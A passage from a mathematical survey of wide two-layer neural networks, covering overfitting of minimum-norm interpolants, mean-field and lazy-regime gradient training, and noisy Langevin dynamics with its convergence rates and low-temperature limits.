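The functions can still be useful, depending on how we measure the error. Joshi and colleagues study the minimum-norm interpolant with penalised offsets, drawing the inputs uniformly from the unit interval. For 1 ≤ p < 2, the population error, defined as the average of |g(x) − y|^p, stays within a factor of C/(2 − p) of the error of f itself, with probability tending to one. They call such overfitting tempered. For p ≥ 2, which includes the square loss, the overfitting is catastrophic. With Gaussian noise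 and f = 0, the error exceeds any fixed bound with probability tending to one.

The cause is a spike like the tip of |x| in the gap example. Take four neighbouring inputs with labels −1, 1, 1 and −1, where the middle gap is ten times as long as each outer gap. If the interpolant curves the other way on both sides of this group, it extends the two outer lines until they meet in the middle gap, at a height of 11. A straight line between the middle points would stay at 1, but it needs two bends instead of one, which makes the penalty larger when it includes the offsets.

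In general, the spike's height is proportional to the middle gap divided by the longer of the two outer gaps. In units of the average gap, both outer gaps are shorter than a small s with probability about s². The expected p-th power of the height therefore behaves like the integral of 2s^(1−p) near zero, which is finite for p < 2 and infinite for p ≥ 2. At p = 2 the integral diverges only logarithmically, which suggests that the squared error grows roughly like log N.

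If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, a spike can at most double the height, and Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is then tempered for every p ≥ 1. Random inputs can also produce large errors at the ends of the interval, where the interpolant continues the line through the last two points. These two points can be so close together that the error averaged over training sets is infinite even for p < 2.

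Penalising the offsets makes the minimum-norm solution unique, but with noisy labels that solution performs badly under the square loss. With free offsets, joining neighbouring points by straight lines also gives a minimum-norm solution, and its error stays within a constant factor of the noise for every p ≥ 1. The spiked interpolant has the same norm, so the norm alone does not determine whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

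Other architectures may be unable to interpolate noise. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) studies networks with quadratic units, whose outputs are quadratic functions of the input however wide the network is. These networks can interpolate noisy labels only below a threshold sample size, so a vanishing penalty selects a minimum-norm interpolant only below that threshold. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves a risk bound for deep networks that fit corrupted labels exactly, without requiring them to have minimum norm. The bound levels off at a value proportional to the fraction of corrupted labels.

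## Gradient training without noise

The minimisers in the previous sections do not depend on how training begins. Gradient descent moves each unit gradually from its starting position, so its result can depend on those positions and on how long training lasts.

### The mean-field equation

Write the network as an average over its units, g(x) = (1/d) Σ_j c_j σ(a_j·x − b_j), so that the hidden-weight distribution λ has total mass 1. At training time t, let

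r_t(a, b) = ∫ (f(x) − g_t(x)) σ(a·x − b) p(x) dx,

which is the ridgelet transform of the density-weighted residual. The derivative of the population risk with respect to c_j is −(2/d) r_t(a_j, b_j). With respect to the hidden weights, it is −(2/d) c_j ∇r_t(a_j, b_j). Since both shrink like 1/d, the mean-field scaling multiplies the learning rate by d/2. For very small steps this gives

dc_j/dt = r_t(a_j, b_j) and d(a_j, b_j)/dt = c_j ∇r_t(a_j, b_j).

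Each unit moves downhill in the potential Ψ_t(c, a, b) = −c r_t(a, b), so units with positive output weights climb r_t and units with negative output weights descend it. The potential depends on the other units only through the network output.

Let μ_t be the distribution of the triples θ = (c, a, b). For a smooth test function h, the chain rule gives

d/dt ∫ h dμ_t = (1/d) Σ_j ∇h(θ_j)·dθ_j/dt = −∫ ∇h·∇Ψ_t dμ_t.

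This is the weak form of the continuity equation ∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇Ψ_t), also called the mean-field equation. The width does not appear in it, so a ten-unit network and a continuous distribution of units both satisfy it, with different initial conditions. Mass moves continuously under this equation, so if the units occupy two separate regions, the share in each region changes only when units travel between them.

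An L2 penalty β ∫ c² dμ changes the first equation to dc_j/dt = r_t(a_j, b_j) − βc_j. At rest, c_j = r(a_j, b_j)/β, which is the ridge equation from before. The hidden weights stop moving when c_j ∇r = 0, for example when each unit is at a local maximum of |r|. The joint optimum requires every unit to be at a global maximum of |r|.

In the earlier example with a cosine target and Gaussian inputs, hidden weights that start evenly spread do not stay evenly spread. If the output weights start at zero, then after a short time t, c_j is about t r_0, and each unit has moved by about (t²/4) ∇(r_0²), towards larger values of |r_0|. The average of cos(4πb), which is zero for an even spread, therefore grows like 0.7t².

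### Wide networks follow the equation

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) proves a law of large numbers for stochastic gradient descent. Units start as independent draws from μ_0, and each training step has size ε. At any fixed time t, the distribution of the units converges weakly to μ_t as d → ∞ and ε → 0, if d grows faster than log(d/ε) and ε log(d/ε) → 0.

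The theorem also bounds the error. Let D be the number of parameters per unit, here m + 2. With probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the integral of any test function with size and slope at most 1 differs from its mean-field value by at most

C e^{CT} √max(1/d, ε) · ( √(D + log(d/ε)) + z )

at every step up to time T. For m = 100, d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the factors after C e^{CT} come to about 0.011, leaving out z. The width therefore has to be large compared with the input dimension, but not exponentially large. The dependence on time is much worse. Training longer by 1/C with the same guarantee takes about seven times as many units and steps seven times smaller. The theorem also requires the whole output of a unit, including its output weight, to be bounded, so it doesn't strictly cover output weights that can grow.

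The proof relies on one-pass training, where every step uses a fresh example. The average step then follows the gradient of the population risk, even though nobody can compute that gradient. The sample size is the number of steps, N = T/ε, so it goes to infinity as ε → 0 at fixed T, without a separate limit.

Repeated training on N fixed examples follows the gradient of the training risk instead. The equations are the same, except that r_t is now the average of (y_i − g_t(x_i)) σ(a·x_i − b) over the training set. At a fixed time, this flow approaches the population flow as N grows. Over long times the two flows can move apart, because repeated passes can fit label noise. Bach and Chizat point out that overparameterised networks in one-pass training are more likely to underfit.

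Mei and colleagues tested the equation on two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean and with standard deviations 1 + Δ and 1 − Δ. Their units had no trainable output weights or offsets. With 40 input dimensions and 800 units, histograms of the trained weight vectors' lengths closely matched the numerical solution. For a range of Δ, the best distribution is uniform over a sphere. The optimum for the population risk can therefore be spread out, whereas with N training examples there is always an optimum with at most N positions.

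Another experiment used an activation that first falls and then rises. Initial weights with standard deviations 0.1/√m and 0.4/√m led to different limits, one with low risk and one with high risk. The mean-field equation predicted both, so infinite width alone does not guarantee a good minimum.

### When the limit is a global minimiser

Some bad stationary points come from the starting distribution. In the cosine example, suppose every unit starts with c = 0 and b = ¼. Because r_0(a, b) is proportional to cos(2πb), it is zero for every unit, so the output weights stay at zero. The hidden weights don't move either, because c = 0, and the network keeps outputting zero throughout training.

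*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) shows that a starting distribution covering all directions rules out such limits. Both versions of the theorem assume a smooth convex loss.

- In the first version, the output and the penalty of a unit both grow by a factor s² when all its weights are multiplied by s > 0. The starting distribution has bounded support, and this support separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so every path between the spheres meets it. A distribution covering a whole sphere qualifies.
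- In the second version, the units are bounded, and the output and the penalty both scale in proportion to |c|. The starting support separates large negative from large positive values of c. Setting c = 0 and spreading the hidden weights over all possible positions is enough.

If the mean-field flow then converges in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass has to move to turn one distribution into another, its limit minimises the objective over all non-negative measures. The objective also approaches the same value whether width or time is taken to infinity first.

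The proof of the first version shows why coverage matters. Suppose the flow converges to a limit that is not a global minimiser. Then adding mass in some directions would lower the objective. Near the limit, units in a suitably chosen set of these directions stay there, and they grow exponentially because the force on a unit is proportional to its size. The starting distribution put some mass in the set, and the flow cannot remove all of it in finite time, so the mass there grows without bound, which contradicts convergence. The argument can fail for a finite network, which may have no unit in the set.

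The theorem assumes a regularity condition that is hard to check but fails only in artificial cases. ReLU units need a different parametrisation because their gradient is discontinuous. Chizat and Bach replace each hidden weight by its signed square and fix the sign of each unit. Sigmoid units need an additional assumption about very large hidden weights. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit and Poon, 2026) extends the result to vector outputs and to activations that behave like a ReLU only for large inputs, but still assumes that the flow converges.

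The theorem does not cover the objective of Sonoda and colleagues, because with bounded units the output is proportional to c but the L2 penalty is proportional to c². Training can then stop above the minimum, as a target with two frequencies shows. Let f(x) = cos(πx) + ½ cos(3πx), with standard Gaussian inputs, the activation √2 cos(2πt), β = 0.1 and |a| ≤ 2, so that λ again has total mass 4. Suppose half of the units are at a = ½ and half at a = 3/2, all with b = 0. The best output weights are then 0.34 and 0.17, which give an objective of 0.0298, and every unit is at rest at a local peak of |r|. Moving about a third of the units at a = 3/2 to a = ½ would lower the objective to 0.0268, but these units would have to cross a region where |r| is almost zero, and training pushes them back. Adding a few units everywhere else barely changes the share at each peak, so the limit depends on how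 many units started near each peak.

With a penalty on |c| instead, the output weights at the higher peak would keep growing until both peaks had the same height, no matter how few units were there. Weight decay on both layers of a ReLU network has the same advantage, because the penalty and the network's output scale together.

### Convergence and its speed

The Chizat–Bach theorem does not establish that the flow converges, how long it takes to converge or which global minimiser it reaches. Glasgow and Bruna (2026) give a condition for convergence in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. They train hidden weights without a penalty. Let L_t be the excess risk, the risk minus its lowest possible value, and v_t the root-mean-square speed of the units. Then dL_t/dt = −2v_t², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the distance that units travel between times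 T and 2T by √(T L_T/2).

If L_t falls at least as fast as t^(−q) for some q > 1, the sum of these distances over successive doublings of time is finite. Almost every unit therefore approaches a final position, and the parameter distribution converges to the image of the starting distribution under the map from starting to final positions. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the decay rate is still an assumption.

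Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, prove such a decay, at a rate polynomial in time, for infinitely wide ReLU networks that start close enough to a suitable target distribution. Convergence had not been proved in this setting before, even without a rate. They suggest that starting close to the target may be necessary, since finite ReLU networks can have bad local minima.

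Their simpler model, with positions on a torus, shows why convergence is slow. When the target distribution is uniform, a small deviation with frequency k shrinks at the rate (2πk)^(2−2s), where s describes the smoothness of the kernel. For s = 2 in one dimension, a deviation takes about 39 units of time to fall to 37% of its initial size if k = 1, and about 3,900 if k = 10. The coarse shape of the parameter distribution therefore settles long before its fine structure. ReLU networks with m inputs and no offsets correspond to s = (m + 2)/2, which in the torus model makes frequency k slower than frequency 1 by a factor of k^m.

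A finite-width network must also stay close to the mean-field flow for this long. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replace the exponential dependence on time with a polynomial one under a stability condition. Glasgow and Bruna remove the time limit when L_t falls faster than t^(−2). If it falls like t^(−q), the mean squared difference between the finite and infinite networks is always at most of order d^(−min(1, q/6)), multiplied by a polynomial in m and logarithmic factors. For q = 3, the power of d is d^(−1/2). A similar bound covers finite samples and finite step sizes, even with noisy labels. Glasgow and Bruna's units have no output weights, so the total variation norm is always 1 and a network cannot fit the noise in a large sample. They expect the result to extend to trained output weights but have not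 checked every detail.

They also estimated the decay in simulations of ReLU networks with 32,768 units, training both layers. Their theorem requires the integral of √L_t to be finite. In the simulations, this integral levelled off for all four targets with 128 inputs, but with two inputs it kept growing for the least smooth target.

These bounds concern functions, and Glasgow and Bruna warn that the parameter distributions may not stay close. They model the deviation X of the finite network from the mean-field flow by dX/dt = −κX + e, where κ measures how strongly shifting the units in some direction affects the output, and e is the constant error from having finitely many units. The deviation tends to e/κ, and its effect on the output is √κ X. For κ = 10⁻⁶ and e = 10⁻⁵, the parameters drift by 10 while the output changes by 0.01. When the target distribution is smooth, Glasgow and Bruna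 expect values of κ arbitrarily close to zero. It may therefore be valid to exchange the limits in width and time for the function but not for the parameter distribution.

### Frozen hidden weights remember their start

With frozen hidden weights, there is an exact answer to which minimiser gradient flow reaches. The coefficient function then follows dγ/dt = S*[f − S[γ]]. For any null element γ₀,

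d/dt ∫ γγ₀ dλ = ∫ (f − S[γ]) S[γ₀] dP = 0,

because S[γ₀] is zero. Training therefore never changes the null component. If the target has an exact solution of finite squared size, the limit is the smallest solution plus the null component of the start. In the earlier example of two identical units with u + v = 1, gradient flow preserves u − v. Starting from u = 0.8 and v = −0.4, it ends at 1.1 and −0.1 instead of ½ and ½. An L2 penalty makes the null component decay like e^(−βt), so the network forgets it after a time of several multiples of 1/β.

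If the hidden weights are evenly spread over a very large region, as in the 2021 theorem, SS* multiplies a function by p. Starting from γ = 0, gradient flow on the population risk then gives

g_t(x) = f(x)(1 − e^{−p(x)t}) and γ_t = R[f(1 − e^{−pt})].

At first γ_t grows like t R[pf], and later it approaches R[f] if p is positive wherever f is nonzero. Training time therefore acts much like 1/β, although the shrinkage differs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the shrinkage factor at x = 0 is 0.98 for t = 10 and 0.80 for the penalty β = 0.1. At |x| = 3 both factors are about 0.04. At |x| = 5, training takes until t is almost 500,000 to reach half of the target.

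Training on N examples preserves even more of the initial coefficients. It can change them only by a combination Σ_i α_i σ(a·x_i − b), so their component in a subspace of at least d − N of the d dimensions stays fixed. With 10,000 units, 1,000 examples and independent initial output weights of mean zero and equal variance, this fixed component contains on average at least 90% of the initial weights' squared norm.

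The initial coefficients determine whether this matters for weak convergence. Independent initial coefficients with mean zero contribute only about 1/√d to ∫ h γ dλ, so they disappear from the weak limit. If the mean initial coefficient varies with position, its null component remains in the limit.

The result of training also depends on the loss. With the logistic loss and data that the network can classify perfectly, the weights keep growing and the direction of the function becomes independent of the initialisation. Bach and Chizat report that wide ReLU networks with frozen hidden weights approach, up to scale, the separating function with the smallest L2 norm. When both layers train in the mean-field scaling, any limit has the smallest total variation norm instead.

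### The lazy regime

The scaling of the output can also keep the hidden weights almost frozen. Replace the factor 1/d by 1/√d:

g(x) = (1/√d) Σ_j c_j σ(a_j·x − b_j),

with independent starting output weights of mean zero and ordinary size. Half the gradient with respect to any single weight is now of order 1/√d, so the learning rate needs no factor of d. In a fixed time each unit moves by about 1/√d, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000. The output still changes by an ordinary amount, because d units each contribute a change of order 1/d.

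Since the units hardly move, the network is nearly linear in its weight changes, as Fang and colleagues explain. Its outputs at the training inputs follow dg/dt = K(y − g)/N, where K has the entries

K(x, x′) = ∫ [ σ(z)σ(z′) + c²(1 + x·x′) σ′(z)σ′(z′) ] dμ_0, with z = a·x − b and z′ = a·x′ − b.

This function is the neural tangent kernel. Its first term comes from training the output weights and its second from training the hidden weights. If the matrix K is invertible, the residuals shrink exponentially, so each unit moves a total distance of order 1/√d, however long training lasts. The distribution of hidden weights therefore converges to its initial distribution as d → ∞. If the hidden weights start evenly spread over the region, the premise of the 2021 theorem holds.

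However, the limiting coefficients are different. Training adds Γ(a, b)/√d to the output weight at (a, b), where Γ(a, b) = Σ_i α_i σ(a·x_i − b) and α = K⁻¹(y − g_0) for the starting outputs g_0. Let τ² now be the variance of the starting output weights. The change in ∫ h dν, the integral of a test function against the parameter distribution, tends to

∫ hΓ dλ + τ² ∫ ∇h·∇Γ dλ.

The second term comes from hidden weights that each move by a vanishing amount. Their effective weights are of order 1/√d, large enough for these shifts to add up. The random starting weights also contribute a Gaussian random variable whose variance, τ² ∫ h² dλ, does not shrink as the width grows. So although λ converges, the full parameter distribution has no fixed weak limit unless the output weights start near zero.

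### Weight decay over long training

Weight decay eventually removes the random starting weights, but it can also end the lazy regime. First suppose it applies only to the output weights, through a penalty ω Σ_j c_j² with ω independent of the width. In terms of the coefficients γ_j = √d c_j, the network is again an average over units, the penalty is (ω/d) Σ_j γ_j², and training follows

dγ_j/dt = r_t(a_j, b_j) − ωγ_j and d(a_j, b_j)/dt = (γ_j/d) ∇r_t(a_j, b_j).

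This is the penalty scaling that the 2021 theorem requires, with β = ω. The starting coefficients are of order √d and decay like e^(−ωt), so they are negligible once t is well above (log d)/(2ω). By then the hidden weights have moved by about 1/(ω√d), and afterwards they move at a speed of order 1/d. So while t is well above (log d)/(2ω) but well below d, the output weights have reached the ridge solution and the hidden weights are still close to their starting positions. With 10,000 units and ω = 0.1, this stage begins at about t = 100 and lasts until t is of order 10,000. The theorem describes the network during this stage if the hidden weights started evenly spread. After that, the units gather at the peaks of |r| and are no longer evenly spread.

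Decay on the hidden weights ends the lazy regime sooner. At a fixed rate ω, it multiplies them by about e^(−ωt), so they have moved substantially by time t = 1/ω, whatever the width d. If a ReLU unit's output weight c and its hidden vector, including the offset, have equal length, this length grows at the rate |r|/√d − ω when the hidden vector points towards a peak of |r| and c has the same sign as r. The zero function minimises the penalised loss if ω√d exceeds the absolute value of the average of y_i σ(a·x_i − b) over the data for every hidden vector (a, b) of length 1. If the largest of these absolute values is 0.5 and ω = 0.001, this happens above a width of 250,000. Making ω shrink like 1/√d avoids this collapse to zero and keeps the strength of the total variation penalty fixed. The decay then takes a time of order √d to move the hidden weights by an amount that does not vanish with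 width.

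## Gradient training with noise

Without noise, gradient descent can leave units stuck at a lower peak of |r|, and the final parameter distribution can depend on where they started. Adding small random noise to every weight at each step removes this dependence. The limiting distribution is then unique, but it is a blurred version of the noiseless optimum and can take extremely long to reach.

### From random steps to entropy

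Write θ = (c, a, b) for the weights of one unit, D for their number and μ for the distribution of θ over the units. The L2 penalty now covers all the weights, so half the penalised risk is

G(μ) = ½ ∫ (f − g)² dP + (β/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² dμ, with g(x) = ∫ c σ(a·x − b) dμ.

As in the noiseless equation, each unit moves downhill in a potential, here Ψ(θ) = −c r(a, b) + (β/2)‖θ‖², where r is the ridgelet transform of the density-weighted residual. A noisy step of size ε changes θ_j to

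θ_j − ε∇Ψ(θ_j) + √(2ετ) ξ_j,

where ξ_j is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and τ is the temperature.

To see what the noise does, follow the average of a smooth test function h over the units. The gradient part of the step changes h(θ_j) by −ε∇h·∇Ψ. The random part has mean zero, so its first-order effect averages out, but its second-order effect is ετΔh, where Δh is the sum of the second derivatives of h. For small steps and many units, the density μ_t therefore satisfies

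∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇Ψ_t) + τΔμ_t.

This evolution is known as mean-field Langevin dynamics. Since ∇μ = μ∇log μ, we can write the last term as τ div(μ∇log μ), which gives

∂μ_t/∂t = div( μ_t ∇(Ψ_t + τ log μ_t) ).

This is the noiseless equation with an extra potential τ log μ, which pushes units out of crowded regions. The extra potential is, up to a constant, the derivative of τ ∫ μ log μ dθ with respect to μ. Noisy training therefore decreases

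F(μ) = G(μ) + τ ∫ μ log μ dθ,

where the last integral is the negative entropy of μ. The randomness of ordinary stochastic gradient descent has no such effect in this limit. Its displacements are of order ε, while those of the added noise are of order √ε.

The risk is convex in μ, the L2 penalty is linear, and the negative entropy ∫ μ log μ dθ is strictly convex, so F is strictly convex. It therefore has at most one minimiser, since the average of two different minimisers would have a lower F than either. The negative entropy alone has no minimiser, because spreading the units out further always lowers it. The L2 penalty prevents them from spreading out indefinitely. If the target is zero, for example, the minimiser is a Gaussian with variance τ/β in every coordinate.

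### The Gibbs condition

At the minimiser, Ψ + τ log μ must be constant, since otherwise moving a little mass would lower F. Solving for μ gives the Gibbs condition

μ(θ) = exp(−Ψ_μ(θ)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the total mass 1. The subscript is a reminder that the potential depends on μ itself, through the residual f − g. The condition is therefore an equation to solve.

For N training examples, r(a, b) is the average of e_i σ(a·x_i − b), where e_i = y_i − g(x_i). The N residuals e_i determine the density, and the density must produce those same residuals. This gives N nonlinear equations in the N residuals, whereas the N equations for ridge regression with fixed hidden weights are linear. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022) show in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* that solving the nonlinear equations is equivalent to maximising a concave function of N numbers.

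We can integrate out the output weight exactly. For given hidden weights, −Ψ/τ is quadratic in c, so c has a Gaussian distribution with mean r(a, b)/β and variance τ/β. The mean is the coefficient function γ, and γ = r/β is the ridge equation from before. What remains is the hidden-weight distribution:

λ(a, b) ∝ exp( β[γ(a, b)² − ‖(a, b)‖²] / (2τ) ).

This is a Gaussian tilted towards positions where |γ| is large. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the density at a position with γ = 1 is about 150 times the density at a position with γ = 0 that is the same distance from the origin.

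### Ridge-solved output weights

In *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, Takakura and Suzuki (2024) study a network whose output weights train so much faster than its hidden weights that the output weights are always at the ridge solution. Noise acts only on the hidden weights. Although the ridge solution depends on λ in a complicated way, the objective obtained by substituting it is convex in λ. They allow separate penalties for the two layers, but their hidden-weight distribution has the same tilted Gaussian form as above.

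With equal penalties, noisy training of both layers has the same limit. Substituting the Gaussian distribution of c into F gives the objective of Takakura and Suzuki, up to a constant. The only difference is that the noise scatters individual output weights around γ.

The tilt adapts the network's kernel to the target. Takakura and Suzuki study the alignment between kernel and target, a number between 0 and 1, for targets that depend on a single direction of the input. The alignment is at most of order 1/√m before training, where m is the input dimension, and training raises it to a level that does not shrink with m. They also find that label noise pushes the hidden weights towards a kernel with a larger effective dimension, a drawback they counter by adding further noise to the labels during training.

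Strong noise on the hidden weights can also make the premise of the 2021 theorem hold. In the bounded region of that theorem, the hidden weights need no penalty, so λ is proportional to exp(C₀βγ²/(2τ)), where C₀ is the total mass of λ. As τ → ∞, λ becomes uniform and γ becomes the ridge solution for evenly spread units. In the earlier example with a cosine target, Gaussian inputs, β = 0.1 and C₀ = 4, the exponent at the highest peaks of |γ| is 0.9/τ for evenly spread units. At τ = 10, units are then only about 9% denser at the peaks than where γ is zero. Near the joint optimum, the exponent at the peaks is about 0.006/τ, so the units gather there only if τ is well below 0.006.

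### How long convergence takes

Nitanda and colleagues and, independently, Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, prove that noisy training converges exponentially fast. For two densities μ and ν, let KL(μ‖ν) = ∫ μ log(μ/ν) dθ, which is zero only if they are equal. Their proofs assume a log-Sobolev inequality,

KL(μ‖ν) ≤ (1/(2ρ)) ∫ ‖∇log(μ/ν)‖² dμ,

with the same ρ > 0 for every μ and for every Gibbs density ν that a potential of the network can produce. A small ρ typically means that ν has well-separated peaks, so that random motion takes long to carry units from one to another.

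The argument compares μ_t with ν_t, the Gibbs density for the current potential Ψ_t. By the evolution equation, F falls at the rate τ² ∫ ‖∇log(μ_t/ν_t)‖² dμ_t, and the log-Sobolev inequality makes this at least 2ρτ² KL(μ_t‖ν_t). Convexity gives F(μ_t) − F(μ*) ≤ τ KL(μ_t‖ν_t), where μ* is the minimiser. Combining the two,

F(μ_t) − F(μ*) ≤ e^{−2ρτt} (F(μ_0) − F(μ*)).

Convexity also gives τ KL(μ_t‖μ*) ≤ F(μ_t) − F(μ*). Both the function and the parameter distribution therefore converge, and the distribution converges in KL divergence, which is stronger than weak convergence.

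The constant ρ can be tiny at low temperature. If each unit's output is at most K in absolute value and each label is at most K′, Chizat shows for the square loss that ρ is at least (β/τ) exp(−2K(K + K′)/τ). With K = K′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound guarantees that the gap in F falls to 37% of its initial value within time of about 270 at τ = 1, 15,000 at τ = 0.5 and 10¹⁸ at τ = 0.1.

Actual training can be much faster. Nitanda and colleagues trained 1,000 tanh units on 1,000 examples with five inputs at τ = 0.01, where the same formula would allow rates as low as e⁻⁴⁰⁰. They tracked a computable upper bound on the remaining gap, τ KL(μ_t‖ν_t), which fell close to zero by the end of training.

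Some slowdown at low temperature is real, however. In the earlier example with two frequencies, units at the lower peak of |r| could not reach the higher one. If ridge regression sets the output weights at every moment, a potential barrier of about 0.0058 separates these units from the higher peak. Noise carries them over the barrier, but the crossing time grows roughly like exp(0.0058/τ), which is about 300 at τ = 0.001 and 100,000 at τ = 0.0005.

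The formula for ρ also does not cover standard units, because c σ(a·x − b) is unbounded when c is free. Takakura and Suzuki avoid this problem by not treating c as a coordinate of the moving unit. If |σ| ≤ 1 and the labels are at most Y in absolute value, then |γ| ≤ Y/β, so the tilt changes log λ by at most Y²/(2βτ). However, the guarantee then worsens exponentially in 1/(βτ), so a weak penalty weakens it as much as a low temperature does.

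### Finite width at all times

Without noise, the error bound for a network of width d grows exponentially with training time. In their paper, Nitanda and colleagues had only a bound of this kind for finite width and left improving it to future work. Noise makes an improvement possible because the dynamics contract towards one limit, so old errors decay while new ones arise.

According to Glasgow and Bruna, Suzuki and co-authors (2022) showed that the error is of order 1/d uniformly over time. Takakura and Suzuki use the framework of *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023) to prove a similar bound when the output weights are found by ridge regression. Apart from an initial term that decays exponentially, the expected objective per unit exceeds its infinite-width minimum by at most a constant times 1/d + ε, however long training lasts.

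The constants still depend on temperature. Nitanda and colleagues bound the error from finite steps by a term of order ε/(ρτ). Since the guaranteed ρ is exponentially small at low temperature, the steps must also be exponentially small to keep this bound small.

Noise keeps the units of a finite network moving throughout training. When the steps are very small, the joint density of the units converges to one proportional to exp(−d G_d/τ), where G_d is half the penalised risk as a function of all d units' weights. This formula is explicit but has dD variables. As the width grows, the distribution of a single unit approaches the solution of the Gibbs condition, and an integral ∫ h dμ over the finite network typically fluctuates around its limit by order 1/√d.

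### A uniform bound without added noise

A strong enough L2 penalty can also stop errors from accumulating. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, study one-pass stochastic gradient descent with steps of size α/d and no Gaussian noise, so the limit is the noiseless mean-field equation with a penalty. Suppose that labels are at most Y and unit outputs at most B in absolute value, that the gradient of a unit's output is at most M, and that this gradient is L-Lipschitz in the unit's weights. Their ridge condition is

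β > (Y + B)L + M².

If the network is also wide enough, then at any training time t, with probability at least 1 − δ, the integral of a fixed 1-Lipschitz test function differs from its mean-field value by at most

C √( (1 + log(2/δ)) / d ),

where C depends on neither t nor d. This replaces the factor e^{CT} in the bound of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. The same bound holds for predictions, up to a constant factor.

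When all 1-Lipschitz test functions must be controlled at once, the rate slows to d^(−1/D) for large D, apart from the term with δ. With D = 102 and a million units, d^(−1/D) is 0.87, compared with 0.001 for a single test function. Guillin and colleagues recover the rate 1/√d for a distance that averages over one-dimensional projections of the weights.

The ridge condition severely restricts what the network can learn. At each step, all units see the same example and the same residual. Subtracting the updates of two units shows that the distance between them shrinks by a factor of at most

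1 − (α/d)(β − (Y + B)L),

which is below 1 under the condition. All units therefore end up at the same position, and the limiting parameter distribution is a single point mass. If the gradient of a unit's output vanishes at zero weights, as it does for a tanh unit with a trained output weight, that position is zero and so is the network function. The theorem shows that uniform control is possible without noise, but only where the penalty overwhelms the data.

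### More training examples

Nitanda and colleagues treat the training risk and the population risk alike, so there is a Gibbs density μ_N for N examples and another, μ*, for the population. The Gibbs condition gives a simple bound on the distance between them. Write the condition for both densities, subtract, and integrate the difference against μ_N − μ*. The risk term has a favourable sign because the risk is convex, and Pinsker's inequality, KL(μ‖ν) ≥ ½ (∫ |μ − ν| dθ)², turns the entropy term into a distance. For bounded units the result is

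∫ |μ_N − μ*| dθ ≤ (1/τ) sup_θ | (1/N) Σ_i e_i Φ(θ, x_i) − E[eΦ(θ, x)] |,

where Φ(θ, x) is the output of one unit, e is the residual of the population minimiser, and E is the average over the population.

The right-hand side is the largest sampling error over all possible units. For common bounded units, it is of order 1/√N with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The parameter distribution therefore converges as N grows, even with noisy labels. The bound has the same form as the one for ridge regression with fixed hidden weights, with 1/τ in place of 1/β.

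If inputs and labels are bounded, the rate of convergence in time has a lower bound that does not depend on the sample size N. The order of the limits in width, time and sample size should therefore not matter at a fixed temperature τ, though it does matter if the temperature also falls. For any fixed τ the limit is a smooth density, whereas for a fixed training set the noiseless objective has an optimum concentrated on at most N positions.

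### Lowering the temperature

How much does the noise cost? Take a noiseless optimum and blur it with a Gaussian of variance τ in every coordinate. This raises G by an amount of order Dτ and adds an entropy term of about (Dτ/2) log(1/τ). The minimum of F is therefore at most of order Dτ log(1/τ) above the minimum of G. (The proof that Chizat gives uses the entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian and so misses the factor D, which does not affect his rates in time.)

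This suggests lowering the temperature during training, as in simulated annealing. Chizat proves that if τ falls like α/log t with α large enough, G approaches its noiseless minimum, with a gap of order (log log t)/log t. Ignoring constants, the gap is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and still 0.12 at t = 10¹². In the special case where units do not interact, convergence fails if τ falls faster than 1/log t.

In practice, faster cooling may still help. Chizat tried a temperature proportional to 1/(t + 1) on a two-dimensional problem, fitting 50 particles to a target distribution of 10 points. Annealing consistently reached a lower objective than noiseless descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima. The problem is far smaller than training a network, so the result is weak evidence about how cooling should depend on the number of weights.

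Noise can also determine which of several equally good optima training reaches. In the cosine example with free hidden weights, the total absolute output weight can be divided in any way among four positions. The objective does not change if we swap these positions with the appropriate signs. Since F has only one minimiser, that minimiser must have the same symmetry at every temperature. As τ → 0, each position therefore gets a quarter of the units.

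### Piecewise linear functions from ReLU units

*Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) shows that, for ReLU units with one-dimensional inputs, the function produced by the Gibbs distribution becomes piecewise linear at low temperature. It has at most three bends between consecutive training inputs, counting any at the inputs themselves. If there are three, two are at the inputs and one lies between them.

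The Gibbs condition shows where bends can occur. Take the units with a > 0 that bend at x, so that b = ax. Such a unit outputs ca(x_i − x) at training inputs to the right of x and zero at the others. Its potential is

(β/2)(c² + (1 + x²)a²) − ca q(x), with q(x) = (1/N) Σ_{x_i > x} e_i (x_i − x).

For a fixed x this is quadratic in c and a. If |q(x)| < β√(1 + x²), its minimum is at c = a = 0, so at low temperature the units that bend at x have tiny weights and contribute almost no curvature. Bends can remain only where |q(x)| reaches β√(1 + x²). Between two neighbouring inputs, q is a straight line while √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, so the bound is reached at only a few points. Units with a < 0 give a similar condition with the inputs on the left. The factor √(1 + x²) also appeared in the minimum-norm problem with penalised offsets.

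The theorem requires τ/β^(7/4) → 0, so the penalty may also vanish, but more slowly than the temperature. It also replaces the ReLU and the weights with bounded versions, using a cut-off that grows exponentially in 1/τ.

Shevchenko and colleagues leave open whether different sequences of temperatures lead to the same piecewise linear function. They expect the limits to minimise the noiseless objective. If so, and if the network also had an unpenalised linear term, the uniqueness result of Boursier and Flammarion would imply that all the sequences lead to the same function at fixed β, because under the square loss all minimisers have the same outputs at the training inputs.

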